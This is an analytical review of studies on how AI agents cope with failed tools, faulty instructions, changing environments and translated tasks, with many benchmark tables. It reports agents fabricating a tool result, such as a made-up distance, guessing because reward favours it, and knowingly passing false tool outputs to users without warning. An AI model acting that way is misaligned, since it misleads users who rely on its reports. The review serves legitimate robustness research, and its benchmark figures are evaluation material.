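Some tests had no solution, either because the question lacked a necessary detail or because a tool failed and no other tool could do its job. When the distance tool failed, the imitation model responded that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The reinforcement learning model reported the failure, then estimated 10,000 metres in one run and correctly refused to answer in another. In the unsolvable tests with a failed tool, the imitation model refused only 0.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model.

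The reinforcement learning model's behaviour is unsurprising given the reward formula. Every training question had an answer, so a refusal in the correct format would earn 0.2, while a guess in the same format with probability p of being right would earn 0.2 + 0.8p on average. Guessing never earns less on average than refusing, and each correct guess trains the model to guess more.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this more directly with the same Qwen model and mathematics problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model refused only 2% of unanswerable problems. They then made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to them. Refusals rose to 90%. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of harder competition problems.

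The training also raised refusals on unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99%. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model now refuses factual questions it could answer. Simply refusing is also rarely the most useful response when an agent is missing a detail. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a three-billion-parameter model to decline first and then ask for the missing information. A refund assistant should do the same when a customer leaves out the order number.

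### Training on disturbed examples

Lv and colleagues' remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, keeps imitation but changes the demonstrations:

D_new = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean)

D_clean is the original set of demonstrations, G is a procedure that disturbs them, and α is the proportion of disturbed examples, normally 0.3. Some disturbed examples insert an unexpected reply partway through a run and show how to recover from it. Others insert a fatal error and show a refusal. Still others rewrite the tools' names and documentation.

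The table shows results after 800 steps. The accuracy figures are percentage changes from the clean score, so −50.4 means that accuracy fell from 82.3 to 40.8 when the price tool was given a new meaning.

| Training examples | Familiar name, new meaning | Reply naming a replacement | Reversed order | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With recoveries only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
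| With refusals only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With renaming only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three, α = 0.2 | −6.9 | −7.7 | −15.8 | 90.4% |
| All three, α = 0.3 | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |
| All three, α = 0.4 | −5.3 | −7.8 | −11.1 | 96.4% |

The starting points for two of the columns don't match the detailed results elsewhere in the paper, which imply losses of 21% to 41% when a reply names a replacement and 52% when the order is reversed, so the size of those two improvements is uncertain.

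The gain in refusals is large and probably real. An agent could reach 99.6% by refusing everything, but this one still answered most of the solvable questions in the other columns. But the model learned to refuse only when its training included refusals, and learning to recover from unexpected replies hardly helped.

As with the synthetic questions for knowledge bases, part of the improvement comes from making the test conditions less new to the model. Lv and colleagues generated the training disturbances without reference to the test's specific variations, but both the training and the test include fatal errors and replies that redirect the agent. The renaming result is more encouraging because renaming alone accounted for most of the improvement on that test, even though none of the renaming examples reversed the order of the tools. When names vary during training, a model has to read the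 descriptions to choose the right tool, and that habit appears to carry over to changes it hasn't seen.

### Fewer routes to success

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of things an agent tries. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small models on grid puzzles such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. They measured pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and pass@8, the share of puzzles solved in at least one of eight attempts. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on Sokoban from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered its pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. The model became more reliable on some puzzles but lost the varied attempts that used to solve others, a pattern the researchers call exploration collapse.

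The team links it to unfamiliar surroundings, because both measures rose in a simulated household and a simulated shop, whose text descriptions were much easier for the model to predict. The pattern varied even among the puzzles. On Sokoban, pass@8 rose for two of the four models and barely moved for a third. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, it fell for all four. Each result comes from a single training run.

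Their remedy is to have the model play first, then fine-tune it to describe the current state of the board and predict the next one, using the true states from the simulator. Reinforcement learning then follows. This raised the Sokoban score to 59.8% with one attempt and 69.5% with eight. But the knowledge was specific to the game. A model trained this way on Sokoban scored 15.9% on FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%.

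Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found no collapse in a more familiar kind of task. They tested the same Qwen model as Lv and colleagues on 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the untrained model solved 77 at least once, the reinforcement learning model 81 and the imitation model 73. Compared with the untrained model, the reinforcement learning model gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. Its advantage over the imitation model is less likely to be chance, since it solved nine questions that the imitation model never did, and the reverse happened only once. The imitation model used LoRA here, so full fine-tuning can't be the only reason imitation narrows an agent.

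Neither experiment changed the tools after training, so the connection to OpenAgent is indirect. But an agent that knows only one method for getting a result has no alternative when a tool needed for that method stops working.

### Putting the noise into reinforcement learning

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, applied disturbed training to reinforcement learning. The simulated users give vague, inconsistent or rambling instructions, and the tools sometimes fail or return truncated, misleading or padded results. Training starts without noise. The model then makes some attempts at each task in a clean environment and some in a noisy one, and the method compares each attempt only with others from the same environment. When the success rates in the two environments come within five points, the noise becomes harder and is added to more attempts, up to half of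 the total.

On noisy retail tasks, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 36.4% after reinforcement learning with noise, compared with 31.8% after the same training without noise. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 43.2% after training with noise and 37.7% after training without it. Training with noise also raised both models' scores on clean retail tasks by one or two points.

The share of training attempts that contain noise matters a great deal. On noisy food delivery tasks, the smaller model scored 21.5% with the full method, 16.0% when it trained without noise, and only 13.25% when every training attempt was noisy. Leaving out the gradual schedule lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from mixing clean and noisy attempts, which fits Lv and colleagues' finding that results stopped improving once disturbed examples exceeded about 30%.

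### How far a small model in a sandbox can speak for others

To check whether their results depended on simulated tools, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service from the Chinese map company Amap and retrained both models. They found the same patterns, so the failures are unlikely to come from the simulated replies. The test doesn't show whether larger models with broader training would fail in the same way.

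The breadth of training is probably the more important difference. A model that sees the same twelve tools in thousands of examples can safely ignore their descriptions. This is much less safe for a model trained on thousands of tools, because tools with similar names often do different things. Laskar and colleagues saw some of this effect. Models they trained by imitation on a dataset dominated by single calls scored 64.8% on another dataset, while untrained models scored 73.7%. Training on a mixture of three datasets, which included examples from that other dataset, raised the score to 82.5%.

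Larger models may not cope better with noise. In the retail tests with noise, the 32-billion-parameter model still lost 28% of its clean score after noisy training, compared with 24% for the smaller model. Results at seven billion parameters may still understate what the method can do, because *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) notes that smaller models often fail to benefit from reinforcement learning.

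OpenAgent is therefore most informative about a common commercial case, in which a company fine-tunes a small model on its own fixed set of tools. A shop that trained its refund assistant this way should expect errors when `issue_refund` changes its meaning, and could avoid many of them by varying the tool names and including failed calls in the training examples. The experiment provides little evidence about how often frontier agents fail under similar changes, which only direct tests can measure. The argument about reward applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on model size. Any agent that gets no reward for stopping has an incentive to guess, unless its developers include training tasks where stopping is the right answer.

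## Frontier agents given incomplete, superfluous or wrong information

Large commercial models have much broader training than the small one in OpenAgent, but the information they work from can still be out of date, incomplete or wrong. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how ten recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, cope with such faults. They altered one piece of information at a time in realistic office tasks and compared the results with those from the original tasks.

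### Four sources and three faults

In this scheme, an agent gets its information from the user's request, the procedures it should follow, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the descriptions of its tools. Each source can have something missing, redundant or incorrect, which makes twelve kinds of alteration. For the refund assistant, they might look like this:

| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
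|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No order number | A long account of an earlier complaint | A misspelled product name |
| Procedures | No step for checking the date | An obsolete refund policy beside the current one | The wrong name for a tool |
| Carried-over context | No record of which kettle broke | Notes about an unrelated order | A misspelled file location |
| Tool descriptions | `issue_refund` left off the list | Several fake refund tools | The wrong name for a required field |

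A language model wrote each alteration from instructions and worked examples. A separate model checked that only one source had changed, the goal and correct result were the same, the result could still be reached in at least one way, and the task still ran. The team regenerated any alteration that failed a check. When information was missing, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

The rules for incorrect information were fairly mild, allowing misspellings, wrong capitalisation and nearly correct tool names, but no change to the facts that determine the answer. Some published examples go further. In one, notes from an earlier conversation direct the agent to an internal policy memo instead of the company's past filings, and the agent reaches the wrong legal conclusion. The alterations therefore probably vary in severity even within one category, which matters because a Princeton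 study of agent reliability found little loss from milder environmental changes.

The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks devised by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, along with the files and software they would use. These experts estimated that a task takes a professional 1.8 hours on average. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), or Toolathlon, covers 32 applications and scores agents by the state they leave those applications in. Xu and colleagues took 25 tasks from each benchmark and made twelve altered versions of each task, so every model attempted 300 altered tasks per benchmark. All the models ran in the same harness, OpenAI's Codex.

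### What the models lost

APEX-Agents gives partial credit for partly correct work, while Toolathlon tasks either pass or fail. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, changed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, changed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
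| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
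| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model scored lower on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. The average drop was 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, but the relative drop was larger on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the original APEX-Agents tasks and lost almost half of it on the altered ones. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents, but seven of the other nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still scored higher than it on the altered tasks.

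The clean scores apply only to these tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.0 here, but Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports that it fully completed 43.5% of the tasks in the company's own test. Partial credit accounts for some of that difference, and the 25 tasks may be easier than average. For Toolathlon, Xu and colleagues kept only the tasks for which every run finished within their computing budget, which may have favoured shorter tasks.

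Each model normally attempted each version of a task once, so chance accounts for part of every difference. Vidgen and colleagues had eight earlier models attempt every APEX-Agents task eight times. With partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, repeated scores on the same task had an average standard deviation of 0.14. For an average over 25 tasks, that implies a standard error of 0.14/√25, or about three points. GPT-5.6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 lost between 1.0 and 4.9 points on this benchmark, which is too little to distinguish confidently from chance. A loss of 41 points is large enough to distinguish. Chance is also unlikely to explain why all ten models lost points on both benchmarks.

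The Toolathlon figures for individual models are less reliable, because each clean task is worth four points. Qwen3.8-Max solved three of the 25 clean tasks. Its relative loss was 41%, but it would have been 56% if the model had solved four and 11% if it had solved two. GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0 isn't possible from one attempt at each of 25 pass-or-fail tasks, so either that model had extra runs or the figure contains an error. Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that scores on a standard set of programming tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run the researchers picked.

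Some evidence suggests, though, that chance played a limited part in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's Toolathlon results. It solved 7 of the original tasks and 64 of their 84 altered versions. Its score across all the altered versions corresponds to about 64 successes, so it can have solved almost none of the 216 altered versions of the tasks it had originally failed. If its results varied a great deal from run to run, we would expect at least a few successes among those 216.

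### Different weaknesses in different work

On APEX-Agents, faults in the procedures did the most damage, and redundant information did more damage than missing or incorrect information. Several combinations of fault type and location were almost equally harmful. On Toolathlon, information missing from the user's request was far more harmful than any other combination.

The Toolathlon result makes sense because its requests are often already vague, in imitation of real users. Removing another detail can leave an agent unable to proceed without asking. An agent that guesses will usually leave the applications in the wrong state and get no credit. This part of the test therefore measures willingness to ask questions as much as tolerance of poor information.

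These breakdowns cover only five of the ten models. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max account for more than four-fifths of the five models' combined loss, so the pattern there mostly reflects those two. Losses on Toolathlon were spread much more evenly across the five models.

Some of the loss measured for carried-over context may come from the extra text rather than the fault. APEX-Agents tasks don't come with an earlier conversation, so the model that wrote the alterations invented one and put the fault in it. Xu and colleagues describe no run in which the agent received the invented conversation without the fault. In the ALFWorld experiment, even harmless insertions lowered the success rate. Extra text could also account for some of the loss for procedures, which reached the agent as a rough plan attached to the request. An additional run with an accurate plan and conversation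 would show whether the extra text matters in either case.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the source of a fault matters more than its type. They checked whether two kinds of alteration tended to cause losses on the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for pairs that altered the same source, 0.37 for pairs with the same type of fault, and 0.39 for pairs that shared neither. These differences are small, so I wouldn't rely much on this conclusion.

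### Faults that produce no error

Xu and colleagues looked at 67 altered tool lists for Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High on APEX-Agents. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one.

When an agent needs to read a file and finds no tool for it, the problem is evident, and the agent can often read the file another way. If the tool is there but its description falsely limits it to certain file types, the agent passes over a tool that would have worked. Because it never makes the call, it gets no error message that would reveal the mistake. If the agent does use a tool based on a false description, the call may go through without an error and still not do what the agent intended.

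This comparison rests on only 19 rewritten descriptions and 19 removed tools, with net losses of four tasks and one task respectively. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the mechanism. It gave nine models 400 tasks in which a tool returned either a visible error or a plausible but wrong result, which is a silent fault. With a prompt warning that tools might fail, agents recovered from 81% of temporary visible faults and about 28% of temporary silent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing went wrong. Without the warning, it completed 49% when the fault was temporary and visible, and only 6% when it was temporary and silent. The warning raised these to 76% and 28%. The silent faults were false results, not false descriptions, but in both cases the agent gets no sign that it should stop and check.

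Even successful runs can become more expensive. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs on altered tasks used an average of 73% more tokens, the fragments of text that models process and customers pay for. Across all its runs, the number of successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median cost of a success hardly changed, so the increase came from a few runs in which the agent kept repeating the same steps. Successful runs were most expensive when tool descriptions were incorrect.

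In one published run, notes from an earlier conversation named a folder and a search function that didn't exist, and the wrong tool for reading documents. The notes also included an instruction to check the actual tool definitions, but the agent wasted early steps guessing at formats until a call worked on its sixth step. In the clean run, it had made the same call on its second step.

### Noticing the fault

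To find out whether agents noticed that something was wrong, Xu and colleagues read the reasoning and actions in 30 runs where DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt, and in one, it identified a definite problem, concluded that it couldn't complete the task, and stopped without asking the user. It didn't suspect that an instruction, a note or a tool was at fault in any of the 30 runs. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps.

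A banking task shows how little it can take. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add, using the formula

added value = (buyer's multiple − purchase multiple) × target's earnings

where a multiple is the ratio of a company's value to its earnings. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The alteration removed the buyer's multiple from the notes, although the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The request also asked the agent to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which should have been a strong hint that it needed them. The agent dismissed that instruction as irrelevant and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, which is the price of the acquisition.

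The audit covers only one model's failures, and it seems to miss most of the points that model lost. Only 10 of the 30 audited runs come from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell 41 points over 300 runs, equivalent to failing 123 whole tasks. The other runs that lost points may have earned partial credit and so not counted as failures.

Other models do notice faults, at least when they can check the answer themselves. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced correct tool results with false ones for 14 models. In one test, a program the models used for arithmetic returned wrong numbers. The models passed on the wrong number 36% of the time on average, and 34% of the time on problems they had already solved without the tool. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is public, mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs where they gave the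 false number. In well over half of those runs, they had also written down the correct one.

Across arithmetic and web search, models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false information. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave many of those warnings, the rate was 1.5%. An agent can therefore suspect an error and still pass it on to the user, which is arguably worse than not noticing it.

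The web search results are harder to judge. Models repeated plausible false answers 68% of the time, but trusting a search result over memory is often sensible because facts, unlike arithmetic, can change. The source of the number also mattered a great deal. In a comparison, six models adopted 40% of the false results that came from the tool, but under 2% when the user supplied the same numbers. The models could clearly check the answers, but did so much less when the answers came from a tool they had called.

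Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption from 40% to 30% in arithmetic and from 75% to 70% in search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked properly. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on search examples that included resisting false results, but this didn't consistently reduce adoption and made all three less accurate when the results were correct. Training on disturbed examples had better results in OpenAgent, perhaps because many of the faults there were visible, whereas a plausible false search result gives the model nothing obvious to react to.

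### Does a more capable model lose less?

Xu and colleagues compared each model's relative loss with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability. The three highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the overall relationship was weak, and with only ten models it wasn't statistically significant on either benchmark. The rank correlation between capability and robustness, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

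DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score 53 and 52 on the index, but on APEX-Agents DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped to construct the test by choosing which alterations suited each task, which might have made them easier for it to handle. I doubt this explains much of the difference, because its loss on Toolathlon was close to the average.

A model's robustness on one benchmark also barely predicted its robustness on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.05. Some of this mismatch must come from noise in the small Toolathlon scores. Still, a company choosing a model for a particular job would be unwise to infer the model's robustness from a general ranking or from a robustness test on different work.

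Two other studies also found only a loose connection between general ability and robustness. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), an earlier test with unreliable users and tools, found no strong correlation between general reasoning ability and robustness. Among the six open models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. These results are compatible with a weak version of some researchers' claim that robustness simply comes with better performance. In the weak version, stronger models tend to lose less performance, but there are large exceptions.

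### When the rules change during the task

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tests what happens when conditions change while an agent is working, whereas in AgentPerturb the fault is present from the start and stays the same. The agent plays a game on a square grid, where it must collect three key fragments and open a door. It sees only the five-by-five area around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. It can use energy to scan a wider area, reveal hidden cells or try "rule tiles" to discover their effects.

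Hazards can spread to neighbouring cells at any step. Every 25 steps, a hidden weather setting can change how reliable the player's moves are and how quickly its energy runs down. Every 50 steps, the game moves the player to a fixed landing point. From step 100, the player's actions become less reliable and scanning uses more energy. Five models each played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The table gives the percentage of games won, with the average length of the winning games in brackets.

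| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35 steps) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

These figures are a flawed measure of adaptation, partly because the four stronger models mostly won by finishing early. Their average win came well before step 100, when the player's own abilities change, and on the smallest grid it also came before the first forced move at step 50. The main results also include no games with the changes switched off, so we can't calculate how much the changes lowered performance. Even a perfect player would sometimes lose, because only two key fragments lie in the open by default. The third has to come from a hidden cell or from a rule tile, which produces a key at most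 half the time.

The four stronger models did most of their scanning and revealing in the first few steps. After that they mainly moved and occasionally tried to use a tile. Most of the changes came at fixed steps, so if the models had habitually checked again afterwards, there would have been a new burst of scanning around steps 25 and 50. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report no such burst. The prompt had warned the models that the world could change, and the game's log recorded when the environment shifted. GPT-5 mini gathered the most information early on and had the shortest wins. Qwen3 used much of its energy at the start trying tiles and hardly scanned.

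The researchers also varied one condition at a time, with some odd results. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game relocated it every ten steps, perhaps because being moved let it see more of the map. But each setting had only five games, so a single win changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. Across all games combined, several models won more often when the map had more hidden cells. The researchers suggested that uncertainty had prompted the models to investigate, but a simpler explanation is that hidden cells can turn into keys.

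Later studies tested adaptation more directly. In *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026), agents have to discover hidden rules by experiment, recognise when the rules have drifted, and revise their conclusions. Current agents were still limited both in seeking out evidence and in updating their beliefs. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic command-line tasks that agents could already complete. It changed something the successful solution relied on, such as the location or behaviour of a resource, while keeping the task solvable. The agents did substantially worse. They often came across evidence of the change, but failed to work out its cause and carried on with a strategy that no longer worked.

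## The same assistant tasks in eleven languages

Unlike the faults in AgentPerturb, a translation should change only the language of the information an agent receives. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 640 assistant tasks in English and in ten other languages. Every agent did worse outside English, but the translations themselves caused a good part of the drop.

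The tasks come from GAIA2, Meta's English benchmark. Each takes place on a simulated phone, where apps such as email and calendar hold an invented person's messages, contacts and appointments. A verifier compares every action that changes something, including messages the agent sends, with a list of required actions. A program checks the structured parts of each action, and a language model judges the free text.

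The tasks fall into four types, with 160 of each. In search tasks, the agent has to find information in the apps, and in execution tasks it has to make a series of changes. In adaptability tasks, something happens along the way that forces the agent to revise its work. Ambiguity tasks contain an unclear or impossible request, so the agent should ask before acting.

### Keeping a translated task solvable

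Suppose a user asks the agent to reply in the conversation titled "Weekend hike". If the translator words that title differently in the request and in the messaging app, the agent has to look for a conversation that doesn't exist.

To prevent this, the team first had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, translate the contents of the apps. A second pass collected recurring names and phrases into a table with one fixed translation for each. Gemma then had to use that table when it translated the requests and the expected answers, and a last check replaced any leftover English. Identifiers and timestamps stayed unchanged.

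No human corrected the full set of translations, and their quality affects the scores. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, also translated the tasks, and judges rated its translations lower than Gemma's in all ten languages. With Qwen's translations, Gemma's success rate on a single attempt fell from 31.2% to 27.2%, and Qwen's own fell from 32.7% to 28.9%. Both dropped by about four points, so neither agent gained an advantage from translating the tasks itself. A better translator than Gemma might therefore narrow the gap with English.

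### Checking the verifier against people

A language model that judges Turkish badly would make agents look bad at Turkish. To test for this, the team took 153 recorded English runs in which the model's judgement affected the verdict and people had already marked the run as a pass or a fail. They translated the runs and kept the human verdicts, since a faithful translation doesn't change whether the work was right. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

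κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In English, κ was 0.97, meaning the same verdict on 151 of the 153 runs. It was lowest in Turkish, at 0.89, with the same verdict on 145 runs. The judge was slightly stricter in most other languages than in English. It passed 66.7% of the runs in English and 62.1% in Hindi, while human graders passed 65.4% in both.

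The agreement is good, but the test used runs translated from English, not messages that agents wrote in Turkish or Hindi. The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because on adaptability tasks, where several people marked the same runs, agreement between them was only 0.33.

### The loss by agent, language and type of task

The table gives pass@3, the percentage of tasks an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

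| Agent | English | Average of ten languages | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 | 14.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 | 18.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 | 32.5% |

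Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the fewest points, but Claude Opus 4.7 lost the smallest share of its English score. Claude did better in the other languages than any other agent did in English. Kimi scored near zero in the harness the other agents used, so it ran in a different one, which makes its score less comparable.

Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds understates the drop a user would notice. Claude's success rate on a single attempt fell 14 points, from about 71% to 57%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell 17.5 points. It could still find most of the solutions in other languages, but much less reliably.

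The next table averages the published pass@3 results over the four types of task for three of the agents.

| Language | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.7 | 68.4 | 56.6 |
| Spanish | 79.4 | 60.3 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 76.0 | 60.5 | 40.8 |
| Portuguese | 75.2 | 60.9 | 41.1 |
| Turkish | 74.9 | 59.9 | 36.9 |
| French | 74.5 | 60.1 | 41.4 |
| Hindi | 72.6 | 55.9 | 28.3 |
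| German | 71.4 | 60.9 | 40.6 |
| Italian | 71.4 | 60.8 | 40.5 |
| Mandarin | 71.4 | 54.1 | 38.1 |
| Japanese | 69.5 | 51.4 | 32.2 |

GPT-5.4 scored almost the same in all seven languages that use the Latin alphabet and several points lower in the other three. The small Qwen model scored half as high in Hindi as in English. Claude's results follow the alphabet less closely, since it did no better in German or Italian than in Mandarin. Each score has a margin of error of roughly three to four points, so the order of languages with similar scores means little.

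Caciolai and colleagues traced 88 of Claude's failures in Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin to the languages' non-Latin scripts. Most often, the agent searched for a name in the wrong script, such as Chinese characters when the tool expected Latin letters. In many of these runs, it noted both spellings in its reasoning but tried only one. The team estimates that this oversight lowered Claude's scores in those languages by about two points.

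Averaged over the seven agents, the execution score fell by the most points, 16. The ambiguity score fell by only 10 points, but that was a quarter of its low English score. The adaptability score fell the least, and Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost less than three points on it.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

The team tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 on single attempts to see whether the gap between English and the other languages closes as models grow. The gap was 8.1, 7.5, 10.4 and 12.7 points, in order of the models' overall scores. The team concluded that it widens with scale.

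The weakest model lost 45% of its English score, the strongest lost 40%, and the other two each lost 38%. The strongest model lost more points than the weakest mainly because its English score was higher, at 31.6 compared with 17.8. Greater size didn't prevent the drop, but it didn't clearly make it worse either.

More reasoning also helped only a little. The team ran Claude at two high effort settings in Italian, Japanese and Turkish. The higher setting narrowed the average gap on pass@3 from 9.2 to 7.8 points. The gap on adaptability disappeared, but the gap on execution tasks in Japanese was still 18.9 points.

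### More reading, fewer changes

Outside English, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi also used a larger share of their tool calls for reading, such as searching for products or listing conversations. The share of calls that changed something fell from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude, from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4, and from 29.3% to 28.0% for Kimi.

The team interprets this as hesitation caused by poorer understanding, but the total numbers of tool calls suggest that the agents differ. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more calls outside English, but the increase was no larger in tasks where its accuracy fell than in tasks where it held steady. Claude made 11 fewer calls on average in the tasks where it did worse, which looks more like stopping early than hesitating. An agent that stops early may never reach the steps where it would make changes, so a lower share of changes could be a result of failure as well as a cause.

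The agents' arithmetic and handling of categories hardly got worse. Claude's overall failure rate rose by 17 points, of which 10.6 came from making the wrong number of changes and 6.2 from messages that the judge rejected. The next section examines whether an agent that succeeds in two languages also takes the same steps in both.

### Agent, translator or verifier

To learn what caused the gap, the team looked at tasks that Claude solved in English but failed at least some of the time in another language. A language model compared each sampled failure with a successful English run and assigned a cause. The team excluded runs that crashed.

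| Result in the other language | Translation defect | Verifier error | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Solved in some runs | 12% | 13% | 75% |
| Both, weighted by number of failed runs | 34.5% | 10.1% | 55.4% |

The pattern makes sense, because a badly translated request stays the same in every run, whereas an agent's own mistakes vary between runs. Five linguists reviewed 140 of these judgements and confirmed 91% of them. In Japanese they confirmed only 15 of 22, and they attributed several failures to the translation that had been blamed on the agent. They saw the proposed cause before deciding, which may have encouraged them to agree.

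The team also reports that translation made only 6.4% of task and language pairs unsolvable. This is compatible with the 34.5% because the percentages are shares of different things. The larger figure is a share of the failures in the gap, while the smaller one is a share of all 6,056 pairs, most of which Claude solved. Claude never succeeded in the other language in 1,545 pairs. It had always solved 435 of them in English, sometimes solved 382 and never solved 728. The share with a serious translation defect was 59%, 16% and 10% respectively, so:

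(435 × 0.59 + 382 × 0.16 + 728 × 0.10) / 6,056 ≈ 6.4%

This figure leaves out translations that made a task harder but not impossible. The table lists translation as the cause of 12% of failures even in tasks that Claude sometimes solved, so such cases exist.

The same counts suggest that translation affected pass@3 more than the 34.5% implies. Claude solved 5,008 of the pairs at least once in English and 4,511 in the other language, a gap of 497 pairs, or 8.2 points. By the team's rates, about 318 of the pairs it solved only in English had a serious translation defect. If correct translations had let Claude solve all of those at least once, the gap would have shrunk to about three points. This rough calculation relies on sampled rates and applies only to Claude.

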